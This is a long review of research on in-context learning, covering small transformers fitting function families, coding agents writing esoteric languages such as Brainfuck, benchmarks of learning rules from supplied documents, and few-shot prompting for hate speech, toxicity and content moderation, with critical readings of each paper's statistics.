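A model trained on several function families has to select among them. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three of their families and tested it on four kinds of function it had not trained on, including cubic functions and sums of a linear and a quadratic function. In each case its error was close to that of the best single-family model. They call this a low-test-error preference. The name is slightly misleading because the error is measured on the examples in the prompt, which include the answers.

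They also derived the preference mathematically for a simpler case. The training data are a mixture of clusters of linear tasks, each with its own typical inputs and typical coefficients. An ideally trained model then predicts with a weighted average over the clusters. For any two clusters α and β:

weight of α / weight of β = (frequency of α / frequency of β) × exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_fit)

The frequencies are those in training. Ψ_inputs is positive if the inputs in the prompt are closer to α's typical inputs than to β's. Wang and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the prompt, Ψ_fit is at least zero if α's typical coefficients fit the examples with less error than β's. This extends the Bayesian account to prompts for which no trained task is correct. The weight then moves towards the least bad task.

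If α has both the closer inputs and the better fit, its weight relative to β is at least as high as it was in training. If one cluster has the closer inputs and the other fits the examples better, the theorem doesn't determine which gains weight. Numerical tests with four clusters, varying one factor at a time, agreed with the theory. A familiar kind of input can therefore favour the wrong rule, at least when both rules fit the examples about equally well.

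In a related test with a language model, each sentence had a sentiment, a topic and a location, and the labels were meaningless strings such as "RqF". With more examples, the model more often sorted the sentences by the intended property. All three properties are familiar from ordinary text, so the model had to select the right one rather than learn a new rule.

In an earlier paper, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a model on straight lines and sine curves. The model could fit either one, but its predictions were erratic when the examples followed a weighted sum in which both contributed substantially. On such sums, a model trained only on lines at least came close to the line of best fit. Training on more families of functions can therefore make a model less predictable on functions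 that lie between them.

### How wide the training tasks have to be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that a model can go beyond its training tasks if those tasks are varied enough. They used linear functions with ten inputs and treated each function's ten coefficients as an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. In training, they allowed only arrows within a chosen angle of one fixed arrow. An angle of 15 degrees gives a narrow cone of similar functions, while 180 degrees includes every direction.

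They trained 12 models, widening the angle by 15 degrees each time. Below about 120 degrees, a model did well on new functions inside its cone and badly on those outside it. From about 120 degrees, it did almost equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the centre of the cone. The same sharp change occurred at about 135 degrees when the outputs contained noise or the task was classification, and it also appeared with small neural networks.

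Changing the number of inputs or the depth of the model, from two to ten layers, did not move the threshold of 120 degrees. A cone of that width contains 75 percent of all directions in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten, so in ten dimensions the model had to fill in only the remaining 6 percent. But the missing functions were far from the training ones. For example, a test direction at 175 degrees is 55 degrees from the nearest function in training.

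Goddard and colleagues' models beat the Bayesian solution outside the cone because they had not learned it exactly. An exact Bayesian learner gives no weight to functions that never occur in training, so its best estimate always stays inside the cone. Specialisation still helped when there were few examples. Models trained on narrow cones were then more accurate than least squares on functions inside the cone, because they had fewer possible functions to fit.

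*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) had varied the number of training functions, and found that models began to learn new linear functions once that number was large enough. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models to vary both the number of functions and the width of the cone. Models trained on too few functions failed even on new functions inside the cone, while those trained on more functions from a narrow cone succeeded only inside it. Models needed both many functions and a wide cone to succeed everywhere.

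The variety of training inputs may matter too. Goddard and colleagues suspect that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed under severe shifts because their training inputs were too uniform. When Goddard's group restricted the directions of the inputs instead of the coefficients, they found a similar but noisier change at about 105 degrees.

These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, because Goddard and colleagues always tested a model on new members of the family it had trained on, whereas Wang and colleagues switched to another family. Wang and colleagues also trained models on up to a million different linear functions, which didn't help at all with quadratic functions or neural networks. More variety within a family makes a model better at that family, but learning more linear functions doesn't require it to represent a square.

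### Recombining familiar parts

Transfer can also fail when all the functions are linear. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs from a 10-dimensional half of a 20-dimensional space. It failed on inputs from the other half, although least squares would have worked equally well there. They found much the same when they restricted the coefficients instead of the inputs.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for both kinds of result. Suppose functions have 20 inputs, and every function in training uses either only the first five or only the next five. Kwon and colleagues proved for a simplified one-layer transformer that the trained model can also learn functions that combine the two groups, even though no such combination occurred in training. It can't learn the part of a function that depends on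 the other ten inputs. In mathematical terms, it generalises to the span of its training tasks, meaning everything that weighted sums of those tasks can produce. For tasks at an angle θ outside the span, the error with very long prompts is:

error = q × sin²θ + noise

Here q is the number of dimensions in the span, 10 in this example. Without noise, the error is 0 inside the span, 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees. Always answering zero would also give an error of 10, so at 90 degrees the examples do not reduce the error. Tests with GPT-2 models closely matched the theory. Models trained separately on three fixed curves could also learn mixtures of them.

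The span can't be the whole explanation. Even a 15-degree cone contains functions whose weighted sums cover all ten dimensions, yet Goddard and colleagues' models failed outside such cones. The theorem assumes unlimited examples and a simpler model, so it may describe what is possible in principle, while the breadth of the training functions determines how much of that a real transformer achieves. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model also failed on the sum of a line and a sine curve, although that too looks like a mixture of familiar parts. One difference is that their sine curves varied in frequency, whereas Kwon and colleagues combined a few fixed curves. Learning to add known parts may be much easier than identifying an unknown part and adding it at the same time.

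### From small models to language models

These small transformers train only on prompts full of solved examples, so all their training is practice at in-context learning. Language models train on text, where such prompts are rare but the tasks vary enormously. This variety could push them towards general solutions, as a wide cone of training tasks did for the models of Goddard and colleagues. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no measure of the angle between two language tasks. A rule that combines sentiment with topic is probably a mixture of familiar parts, and one based on whether the word count is odd may not be, but these are guesses.

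Language models can fit numerical functions to some extent. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on newly generated functions with up to four inputs. Their errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves, and well below those of a program that copied the output of the most similar example. Retrieval alone therefore can't explain the results. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

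This performance is better than Wang and colleagues' test of Llama would suggest, but the tasks were also easier. They had at most four inputs, all shown as numbers in the prompt. Smooth relationships between numbers are common in tables and scientific text, so although these particular functions were new, similar ones may well have appeared in the training data.

The 120-degree threshold and the exact error rates have no obvious counterparts in language. But the small models do show that a transformer can improve steadily with more examples while fitting the wrong kind of rule. If a language model's accuracy levels off, an experimenter can't tell from the curve alone whether the model needs more examples or has already found the closest rule it can represent.

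## Unfamiliar programming languages and rules given only in the prompt

By June 2026, the best coding agents could solve nearly all of a set of short exercises in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. These agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 problems in each of four rare languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 278, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 36. The agents were given no solved examples. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

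In an earlier test without tools, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the same 320 problems with three examples in the prompt. Its failure was therefore not due to a fixed limit like the one a small transformer can have because of the functions it was trained on.

### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

The earlier test is *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), published in March and revised in May. Its 80 problems range from printing "Hello World" to classic algorithms, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A program counts as correct only if it passes six tests. When they could answer in Python or JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, with or without examples.

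The rare languages are difficult by design. Brainfuck has eight commands that change numbers on a long tape, and Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, compared with 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

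One problem asks for the sum of two whole numbers, which takes a single short line in Python. A model's first attempt in Brainfuck was:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

Each comma reads one character into the current cell of the tape, and the arrows move to the next or previous cell. The part in square brackets repeats until the second cell is zero, each time moving 1 from the second cell to the first. The full stop prints the result as a character.

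With the input "5 7", the program reads the 5 and the space, not the 5 and the 7. It adds their character codes, 53 and 32, and prints character 85, a capital U. A correct program has to skip the space, handle minus signs and numbers with several digits, and convert the answer back into digits. (Sharma and Chopra print this attempt with error messages that the program could not have produced, so their log is not an exact record of the run.)

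### Three solved examples

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt contained documentation for the language. One version added three solved problems. Another let the model revise its program for up to five rounds after seeing the output of the interpreter, the software that runs the code. The models also made eight independent attempts at each problem without examples or feedback. For each language, the table adds up the problems solved by each of the five models, out of a total of 400.

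| Language | Documentation only | With 3 examples | With feedback | 8 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 8 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Befunge-98 | 13 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 31 | 46 | 37 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model in any language, 11.2 percent on Befunge-98 with feedback. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain from examples at 0.8 percentage points, but their results imply 0.25, or 5 more solutions out of 2,000. GPT-5.4's rise from 2 to 7 problems solved on Befunge-98 equals the whole net gain, since gains and losses elsewhere cancel out.

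The statistical test gave p = 0.505, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about half the time if examples had no effect. This is not evidence that examples have no effect, because the scores could not show partial improvement. No model solved any problem above the easiest level under any condition, so on three quarters of the problems, an example that turned a hopeless program into a nearly correct one would not have changed the score. Scores in the rare languages were too close to zero to show a benefit, while those in Python were already too close to 100 percent.

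*EsoLang-Bench* concluded in its ICLR abstract that examples mainly activate what a model knows from training and don't enable genuine learning. That may be true, but these scores can't distinguish a model that learned nothing from one that learned something but still failed the six tests.

The examples were also very simple. The Brainfuck examples printed "Hello World", repeated a line of input and added two integers. None of the three Unlambda examples involved arithmetic. Such programs can show the syntax, but they hardly show how to combine loops, stored values and decisions, which harder problems require. In three of the languages, models failed even in eight attempts, and Sharma and Chopra argue from this that no choice of examples could have helped there. But those attempts had no examples in the prompt, so they can't show whether better ones would help.

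The documentation included short example programs, four of them for Brainfuck, including one that adds two digits. "Zero-shot" here therefore means no examples beyond those in the documentation, and those may already have provided most of the benefit that examples can give.

The three examples also come from the 80 test problems. If every model had copied each example when asked for that program, the five models would have scored 75 across the five languages, but they scored 31. Either Sharma and Chopra left out an example when it matched the query, which they don't mention, or the models often failed to copy a correct program from the prompt.

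### Interpreter feedback and repeated attempts

Feedback raised the total from 26 to 46, a much larger gain than examples gave. (The paper reports Kimi's result on Befunge-98 with feedback as 0 in one place and 2 in another, and the table uses 0.) The feedback listed the input, expected output and actual output of all six tests. The model therefore saw the tests used to score it, and it also had several chances to pass them.

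Eight attempts without feedback solved 37 problems and did slightly better than feedback on Befunge-98. So more than half of the apparent benefit of feedback could come from trying again, although the separate attempts also used a setting that makes the output more varied. Having a second model comment on each failed program added no measurable benefit.

The score of zero on Whitespace is also hard to interpret. Sharma and Chopra attribute it to the scarcity of Whitespace code in training data and the lack of any commercial reason to train on it. The models kept adding visible characters, such as an English introduction, even when told not to. The paper's interpreter rejected these characters, although the paper itself says that Whitespace ignores them. Many programs might still have failed in a more tolerant interpreter, since it would treat the spaces in an English sentence as commands.

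Scarce training data can't be the whole obstacle. As an agent, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 Whitespace problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, solved 65.

### Programs that write programs

Sharma and colleagues had agents work through the 80 problems of each language in one long session. The agents could run code freely and keep files for later problems. They could submit up to three solutions per problem, and learned only how many of the six hidden tests they had passed. This feedback was stricter than the earlier kind, which revealed the expected answers.

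To add two integers in Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, and this one passed. In Python, the agent could name tape cells and reuse arithmetic code, so it no longer had to track every position while writing raw symbols.

GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck show how little of its eventual success came from examples.

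| Condition | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and 3 examples | 2 |
| Documentation and interpreter feedback | 5 |
| Agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent, free to write a generator | 79 |

The top three rows and the bottom two come from different experiments, so the jump from 5 to 29 reflects several changes at once, including unlimited test runs and files that persist between problems. The last comparison is cleaner because Sharma and colleagues changed only one thing, banning generators. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well for GPT-5.4 as those in Python. By using generators, the model had therefore turned much of the unfamiliar task into one it could already do.

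Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass this strategy on to weaker agents. Written advice to build a generator and test it barely helped, but a small library of working code helped the two stronger agents much more, even though it contained no solved problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems without help, 12 with the advice and 64 with the library. For GPT-5.4 mini the figures were 5, 8 and 53, but Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The lack of working code seems to have limited the two stronger agents more than not knowing the strategy.

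These scores became outdated within months. In March, the best agent result on Brainfuck listed on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page was 13.8 percent, and by June GPT-5.4 had reached 98.8 percent.

### Pyth and FORM

Examples can help with a rare language when models start from a higher score. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. They attribute the contrast with their own results to Pyth's closeness to Python, which lets a model reuse what it knows. The higher starting score could also explain the contrast. At 16.7 percent, models were probably close to solving some of the remaining problems, so a modest improvement could be enough to solve them. Testing several languages with equally low starting scores,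 some close to Python and some not, would distinguish between the two explanations.

For a language in professional use, training can achieve more than a prompt. Particle physicists use the language FORM to process very large algebraic expressions. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that without documentation, no model he tested wrote a working program for any of 100 open-ended tasks. He then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 4,633 examples he had checked, most of them programs he had run.

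On the 89 tasks with a definite result, the fine-tuned model matched the expected output in 18.0 percent of cases. The best of the larger models, some of which have 756 billion weights, matched it in 5.6 percent with part of a syntax guide in the prompt. Because the comparison is between training on thousands of examples and prompting with a few pages of documentation, it doesn't show how the larger models would do with the same number of examples in a prompt. The models also had only one attempt at each task, without the test runs that helped the agents so much.

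### Tasks that depend on a supplied document

A prompt can also state new rules outright. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test how well models learn from such material. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the laws of an invented country, altered technical manuals and experimental data. Each context took about 20 hours of work, and the benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the context, a model solved under 1 percent of the tasks, so the answers could hardly have come from training.

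Given the context, ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (21.1) and the newer GPT-5.2 (18.1). On *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test with images, the best of six models scored 0.28, presumably out of 1.

The CL-bench scores look worse than the answers behind them, because a response has to meet every one of its task's criteria, 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, its solving rate would be:

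solving rate = p^16.6

For a rate of 23.7 percent, p would be about 0.92. Real failures tend to occur together, so the true share of criteria met is probably lower, but it could still be far above 23.7 percent. GPT-5.1 also did the grading. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 responses and found its judgements accurate more than 90 percent of the time.

In one task, the prompt contained the manual for a drone delivery system, and the user wanted a command that would bypass the safety checks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. Gemini 3 Pro's answer was right that no such command existed, but its alternative plan omitted the compulsory airspace request and left the drone's number and the destination blank. The answer was mostly sensible, but it met only two of the four criteria and failed.

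Dou and colleagues found that models overlooked part of the context in 55 to 66 percent of failures and misapplied it in 60 to 66 percent, with many failures involving both. The models also broke a formatting instruction in between a third and nearly half of failures. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent.

Solving rates fell as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and the longest inputs. Length may not be the only cause, since the kind of task changes too. Contexts with experimental data or simulations were the longest on average, at 16,700 tokens, and models solved about 12 percent of the tasks in them, compared with 17 to 19 percent in the other three categories. Testing the same task with different amounts of irrelevant material around it would isolate the effect of length.

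The low score on data and simulations is the most relevant to examples, because the model often has to work out a rule from cases in those tasks, whereas the context mostly states the rule in the other categories. However, CL-bench doesn't compare prompts with and without examples. It shows that models use context unreliably even though almost none of the tasks can be solved without it. Calendar questions, where both written rules and examples raised some models' scores, are much simpler, with short prompts and one exact answer.

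### Structure that a model encodes but can't use

A model may fail to use new information even after its activations have come to reflect it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with words placed on an invisible grid. A small version might look like this:

> lamp, river, coat
>
> stone, apple, piano
>
> chair, cloud, goat

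The model never sees the grid. It sees a random walk across it, such as "lamp river apple stone chair cloud apple piano", in which each word is next to the previous one. After enough steps, neighbouring words get similar activations inside the model. Lepori and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i over a stretch of 50 steps. A lower value means that neighbours on the grid are closer together in the model. As the walk got longer, the value generally fell in the four open models tested, OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3.

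They then added examples of a rule, such as "two steps down". In the small example grid, lamp would go with chair and river with cloud, so the answer for coat would be goat. The real grids had 16 or 25 words, and most prompts had ten examples. The open models did badly on most versions. Their best results, around 40 percent, were on the 16-word grid. On the easier "one step down" rule, picking any neighbour from the walk would be right about a third of the time.

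When Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the smaller grid. The models could infer "two steps down" from examples if the prompt gave the positions, so the examples themselves were not the main obstacle. Without the coordinates, the grid pattern was weaker in the activations for the example words than it had been during the walk. Showing the models completed versions of the whole task beforehand didn't help.

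The open models could reliably continue a walk that was already part of their own reply. They struggled to give the next word when the same walk was in the user's message, with only a short interruption before their new reply. The grid pattern in their activations was just as clear in both cases.

Reasoning models did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect. They could also often say that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, though Lepori and colleagues counted that as correct even if the model put the words in the wrong places.

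Calling the pattern in the activations a map may overstate what the models had learned. Neighbouring words keep appearing side by side in a random walk, so a model that mixes information from nearby words could make their activations similar without representing rows, columns or directions. The models may therefore have recorded only which words occur together, which would not be enough to work out what is "two steps down". Whether or not the models had a complete map, the coordinates gave them information that the walk and the examples had not provided in a usable form.

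## Few-shot prompts for hate speech and toxicity

A model may have learned a lot about abusive language but not where a particular dataset or platform draws the line. Several research groups have found that examples do little to help a model decide whether a post is hateful or toxic, even though each example shows a decision about a real post. Examples help more when the model has to use categories that it couldn't have inferred from the instruction.

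### Different definitions and divided annotators

Researchers define toxicity differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) defines hate speech as abusive language aimed at specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane language, which need not be abusive. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) uses toxicity as a broader term that covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. A friendly compliment that contains a swear word would be toxic under the first definition, but Atil and colleagues give it as an example of language that may not be toxic.

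Guidelines also conflict on what makes a hateful post "targeted", a label used in several datasets. According to Edman and colleagues, the guidelines for HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants, count only attacks on an individual as targeted, whereas those for HASOC also count attacks on groups. An insult to all immigrants would therefore be labelled targeted under HASOC's guidelines but not under HatEval's.

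Whether a slur is hateful depends on who uses it and why. One post can use it to attack someone, and another can quote it to protest against the attack. If an example labels an insulting post that contains a slur as "hateful", it doesn't show whether the label is due to the slur or the insult. The prompt would need a second example, with the same slur in a harmless post, to separate the two.

Even people who follow the same guidelines disagree. Atil and colleagues trained six students in three rounds, but the students' agreement on toxicity reached only 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Earlier datasets had scored between 0.46 and 0.64. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets that keep every annotator's vote. The annotators were unanimous on 86 percent of conversations with chatbots, 69 percent of tweets about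 Brexit, and only 42 percent of tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter.

### Toxicity and target groups

In a 2026 paper, Edman and colleagues could not find a few-shot prompt for Qwen3 4B that matched their zero-shot prompt. They report no scores for these attempts, so the size of the loss is unknown, and better examples might have changed the result. In support, they cite Guo and colleagues, who found in 2023 that few-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot ones at hate speech detection, and Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, who found in 2025 that examples helped in some languages but not in others. Dementieva and Fraser also worked on the 2026 paper, so the findings of those two papers are not fully independent.

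Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models on 982 posts and machine-written texts, with up to six examples in each prompt. For each query, they retrieved the most similar texts from their own training data, so examples and queries came from the same source and followed the same guidelines. Without examples, the four models judged toxicity correctly in 73 to 77 percent of cases. Examples improved only GPT-4o, and only when the prompt included at least three.

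Examples helped the same models far more when they had to name the group a text was about, choosing from 24 answers that included "no target". All four models improved, and a single example raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.48 to 0.64. When the task was to mark the toxic words in a text, one example was enough to improve both Llama models, while Claude needed two.

The difference makes sense if examples mainly supply information that the model lacks. Every model already has some idea of what "toxic" means, and six posts are too few to show where six students set the threshold for toxicity. But without examples, a model has no way to determine that this dataset lists "Chinese" separately from "Asian", or that annotators marked the whole sentence as toxic in a third of cases. Krishna Kumar's results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama fit this pattern, since eight correct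 examples barely changed its accuracy on hate speech but nearly doubled it on duplicate questions.

The gain in naming groups may also come simply from the model copying labels, because a retrieved text that resembles the query often concerns the same group. Repeating the test with randomly chosen examples would show how much of the gain remains.

### Hateful memes

In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none. They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and two versions of Qwen2-VL, which read both images and text, on six meme datasets and concluded that in-context learning does not help with meme classification.

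Examples raised accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, including all six for Qwen2-VL 7B, but often without making the model better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. AUC measures that ability as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, regardless of the cutoff between the two labels. The table shows both measures, in percent, for Qwen2-VL 7B on the three datasets with AUC results.

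| Dataset | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 4 examples | AUC, no examples | AUC, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes (race, sex, religion) | 63.2 | 63.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| HarMeme (Covid-19 politics) | 64.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 58.5 | 66.1 | 76.2 | 73.4 |

On MAMI, accuracy rose by nearly 8 points while AUC fell, meaning the model got slightly worse at ranking the memes. The examples must therefore have raised accuracy by moving the model's cutoff to a better place. Something similar probably happened on Harm-P, another of the datasets, where accuracy stayed at about 55 percent but F1 jumped from 22.9 to 65.2. Mei and colleagues attribute such jumps to a better balance between precision and recall. A platform with a few hundred labelled memes could move the cutoff itself, without putting any of them in the prompt.

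HarMeme is the exception, because examples raised both measures for all three models. Its memes concern pandemic politics, and a model is less likely to identify which of them count as harmful than to identify racism or misogyny. With more than four examples, performance didn't improve consistently and sometimes fell below the zero-shot level.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

A majority vote hides how much annotators disagree, so Muscato and colleagues tested whether models can predict that disagreement. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters either no examples or one per class. Some prompts also told the model to consider several perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds. They mainly measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes, which is 0 if the two match exactly.

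The table shows DeepSeek 7B's results on 168 tweets about Brexit when it had to predict only the majority label. The third column is calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1, assuming that the 18 tweets in the smaller class are the hateful ones.

| Prompt | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets found, out of 18 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no examples | 47.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Standard, 2 examples | 52.2 | 1 | 0.21 |
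| Several perspectives, no examples | 64.9 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Several perspectives, 2 examples | 51.7 | 1 | 0.19 |

With the standard zero-shot prompt, the model called every tweet harmless and was still right 89 percent of the time. Adding two examples brought its probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, but the model found only one hateful tweet. Instructing it to consider several perspectives helped more than the examples, and adding examples to that instruction undid most of the gain. There were only 18 hateful tweets, so a difference of four is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer the examples.

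The models did worse when they had to write out the distribution of votes themselves. They tended to repeat stock answers, such as 0.9 for one label and 0.1 for the other, or to predict that all annotators would agree. Between the best zero-shot result and the best few-shot one, cross-entropy, another measure on which lower is better, rose from 0.52 to 0.97 on the Brexit tweets and from 0.32 to 1.25 on the tweets about Covid-19, the election and Black Lives Matter. It fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39, on the chatbot conversations. Two examples can show the format of such an answer but little about how opinion varies from one post to another.

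Choosing examples on which annotators disagreed gave inconsistent results, and putting easy examples first made little difference. Some figures for the chatbot conversations look unreliable, because the paper prints identical rows of results for two different models.

### Harmful video titles

The best evidence that examples can help comes from a broader task. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify YouTube videos as "harmful" or "harmless" by their titles. Half of the videos were harmful, and the harms included hate and harassment but also clickbait, sexual content, misleading information and addictive content such as gambling. Four models had accuracies between 65 and 70 percent without examples, and accuracy was typically 5 to 10 points higher with 8 to 14 examples. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from about 69 to 78.2 percent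 with 8 examples and did not rise further with 14.

The comparison isolates the effect of examples fairly well. For Mistral 7B, the few-shot prompt is the zero-shot prompt with examples added. For the two OpenAI models, the few-shot prompt also drops an instruction to answer in one word. This change is unlikely to explain a gain of 9 points, unless the models often ignored the instruction.

A more important weakness is that neither version of the prompt explains what counts as "harmful". A sensible reader could call a clickbait title annoying but harmless, and examples quickly correct that misunderstanding. When Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of the harm categories for GPT-4o mini, accuracy improved by at most 0.37 points. They suggest that the model can learn the definition from the examples instead. A zero-shot prompt with full definitions is the fairest baseline for this claim,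 because it would separate the effect of the examples from that of the definitions.

A majority vote of crowdworkers, domain experts and a GPT model set the correct labels. This may favour OpenAI's models, which could label titles in similar ways to that model. The examples came from the same dataset as the queries and were chosen to cover the content of each title, so the gain applies to a platform that already has its own labelled titles.

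Comparisons with commercial moderation tools provide little evidence about whether examples in a prompt help. Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, caught 98 percent of the harmful titles, but only half of the titles it flagged were harmful. It must therefore have flagged nearly everything, so its 50 percent accuracy reflects a badly chosen cutoff and a tool built for a different task.

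### Filters for individual users

Examples could also let people set their own filters. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of content a user might want to block: toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews. Every prompt contained examples of some of these, labelled "harmful" or "benign". The researchers then added a few examples that expressed a user's wishes. Because they varied only the added examples, they could isolate the effect of those examples better than by comparing two different prompts.

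In one test, the user wanted to block toxic comments, but the ordinary examples in the prompt contained only spam and reviews. With enough of these, the model blocked over 98 percent of toxic comments even when the prompt had no toxic examples. Adding one or two toxic examples helped only when there were few others. This result is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a new category from a prompt, because the model had already learned that toxic comments are harmful. A category that people rarely call harmful, such as posts that give away the ending of a film, would be a harder test.

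The opposite test is more informative because the user's wish contradicts the model's prior knowledge. The user wanted to allow toxic comments but still block spam and negative reviews. By default, the model still blocked toxic comments. One or two relabelled examples changed this when the prompt contained few others, but their effect faded as the number of spam and review examples grew. Reliable results required at least four relabelled examples. Adding a written statement that toxic comments are acceptable strengthened the effect. With the statement and eight relabelled examples, the model allowed about 99 percent of toxic comments even when the prompt also contained 128 ordinary examples.

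The model still detected spam and negative reviews as well as before or slightly better, so it had not started to call everything benign. In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, large models had resisted fully reversed sentiment labels. Allowing toxic comments may be easier because the prompt changes the label of one category and keeps the meaning of "harmful" and "benign" the same for the others.

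A third test used one harmful text and randomly edited copies of it. Even without the original in the prompt, the model blocked 93 to 97 percent of the copies of toxic comments, and adding one edited copy as an example raised this to above 99 percent. For spam, adding four heavily edited copies as examples lowered the success rate to below 90 percent. Since the test items were copies of the same text, the results show how well a filter catches near-duplicates, not whether one example can define a new kind of harm.

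Zhang and colleagues also report that prompts with many examples match or beat BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned separately for each task. On toxicity, Llama's best F1 was 0.971 and BERT's was 0.969. They tried several prompt sizes for Llama and used the one that scored highest on the test data, so a difference this small isn't evidence that Llama is better.

### Examples from another platform

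In all the successful cases so far, the examples came from the same dataset as the queries. Unusually, Zhang and colleagues also tested examples from other datasets. They labelled 3,000 English posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network, and first classified them using 48 examples from the public datasets of comments, text messages and reviews. They then used 48 examples from Mastodon instead, and finally added a written reason to each one. The middle columns of the table show results for classifying posts as "harmful" or "benign", and the last two show results for classifying them into four categories.

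| Examples | Accuracy | Harmless posts flagged | F1 on spam | F1 on toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 82.9% | 20.3% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Mastodon | 80.0% | 22.4% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Mastodon, with reasons | 90.9% | 1.9% | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Using examples from the same platform did not help the model distinguish "harmful" from "benign" posts, and it slightly lowered F1 on toxic posts. It helped much more with spam. The public examples of spam were text messages, whereas spam on Mastodon is often a post overloaded with links and hashtags. A model can't infer that convention from a text message about a prize. The source of the examples mattered most where the label meant different things on different platforms.

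The reasons affected false alarms more than the source of the examples did. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasons after being given the correct label for each example. These prompts also made Llama write its own reason before the label, so the improvement could come from the reasons in the examples or from the extra reasoning. Atil and colleagues found that chain of thought alone lowered Claude's accuracy on toxicity from 77 to 73 percent, so reasoning without such examples may not be enough. Nobody tested public examples with reasons, which might have worked just as well.

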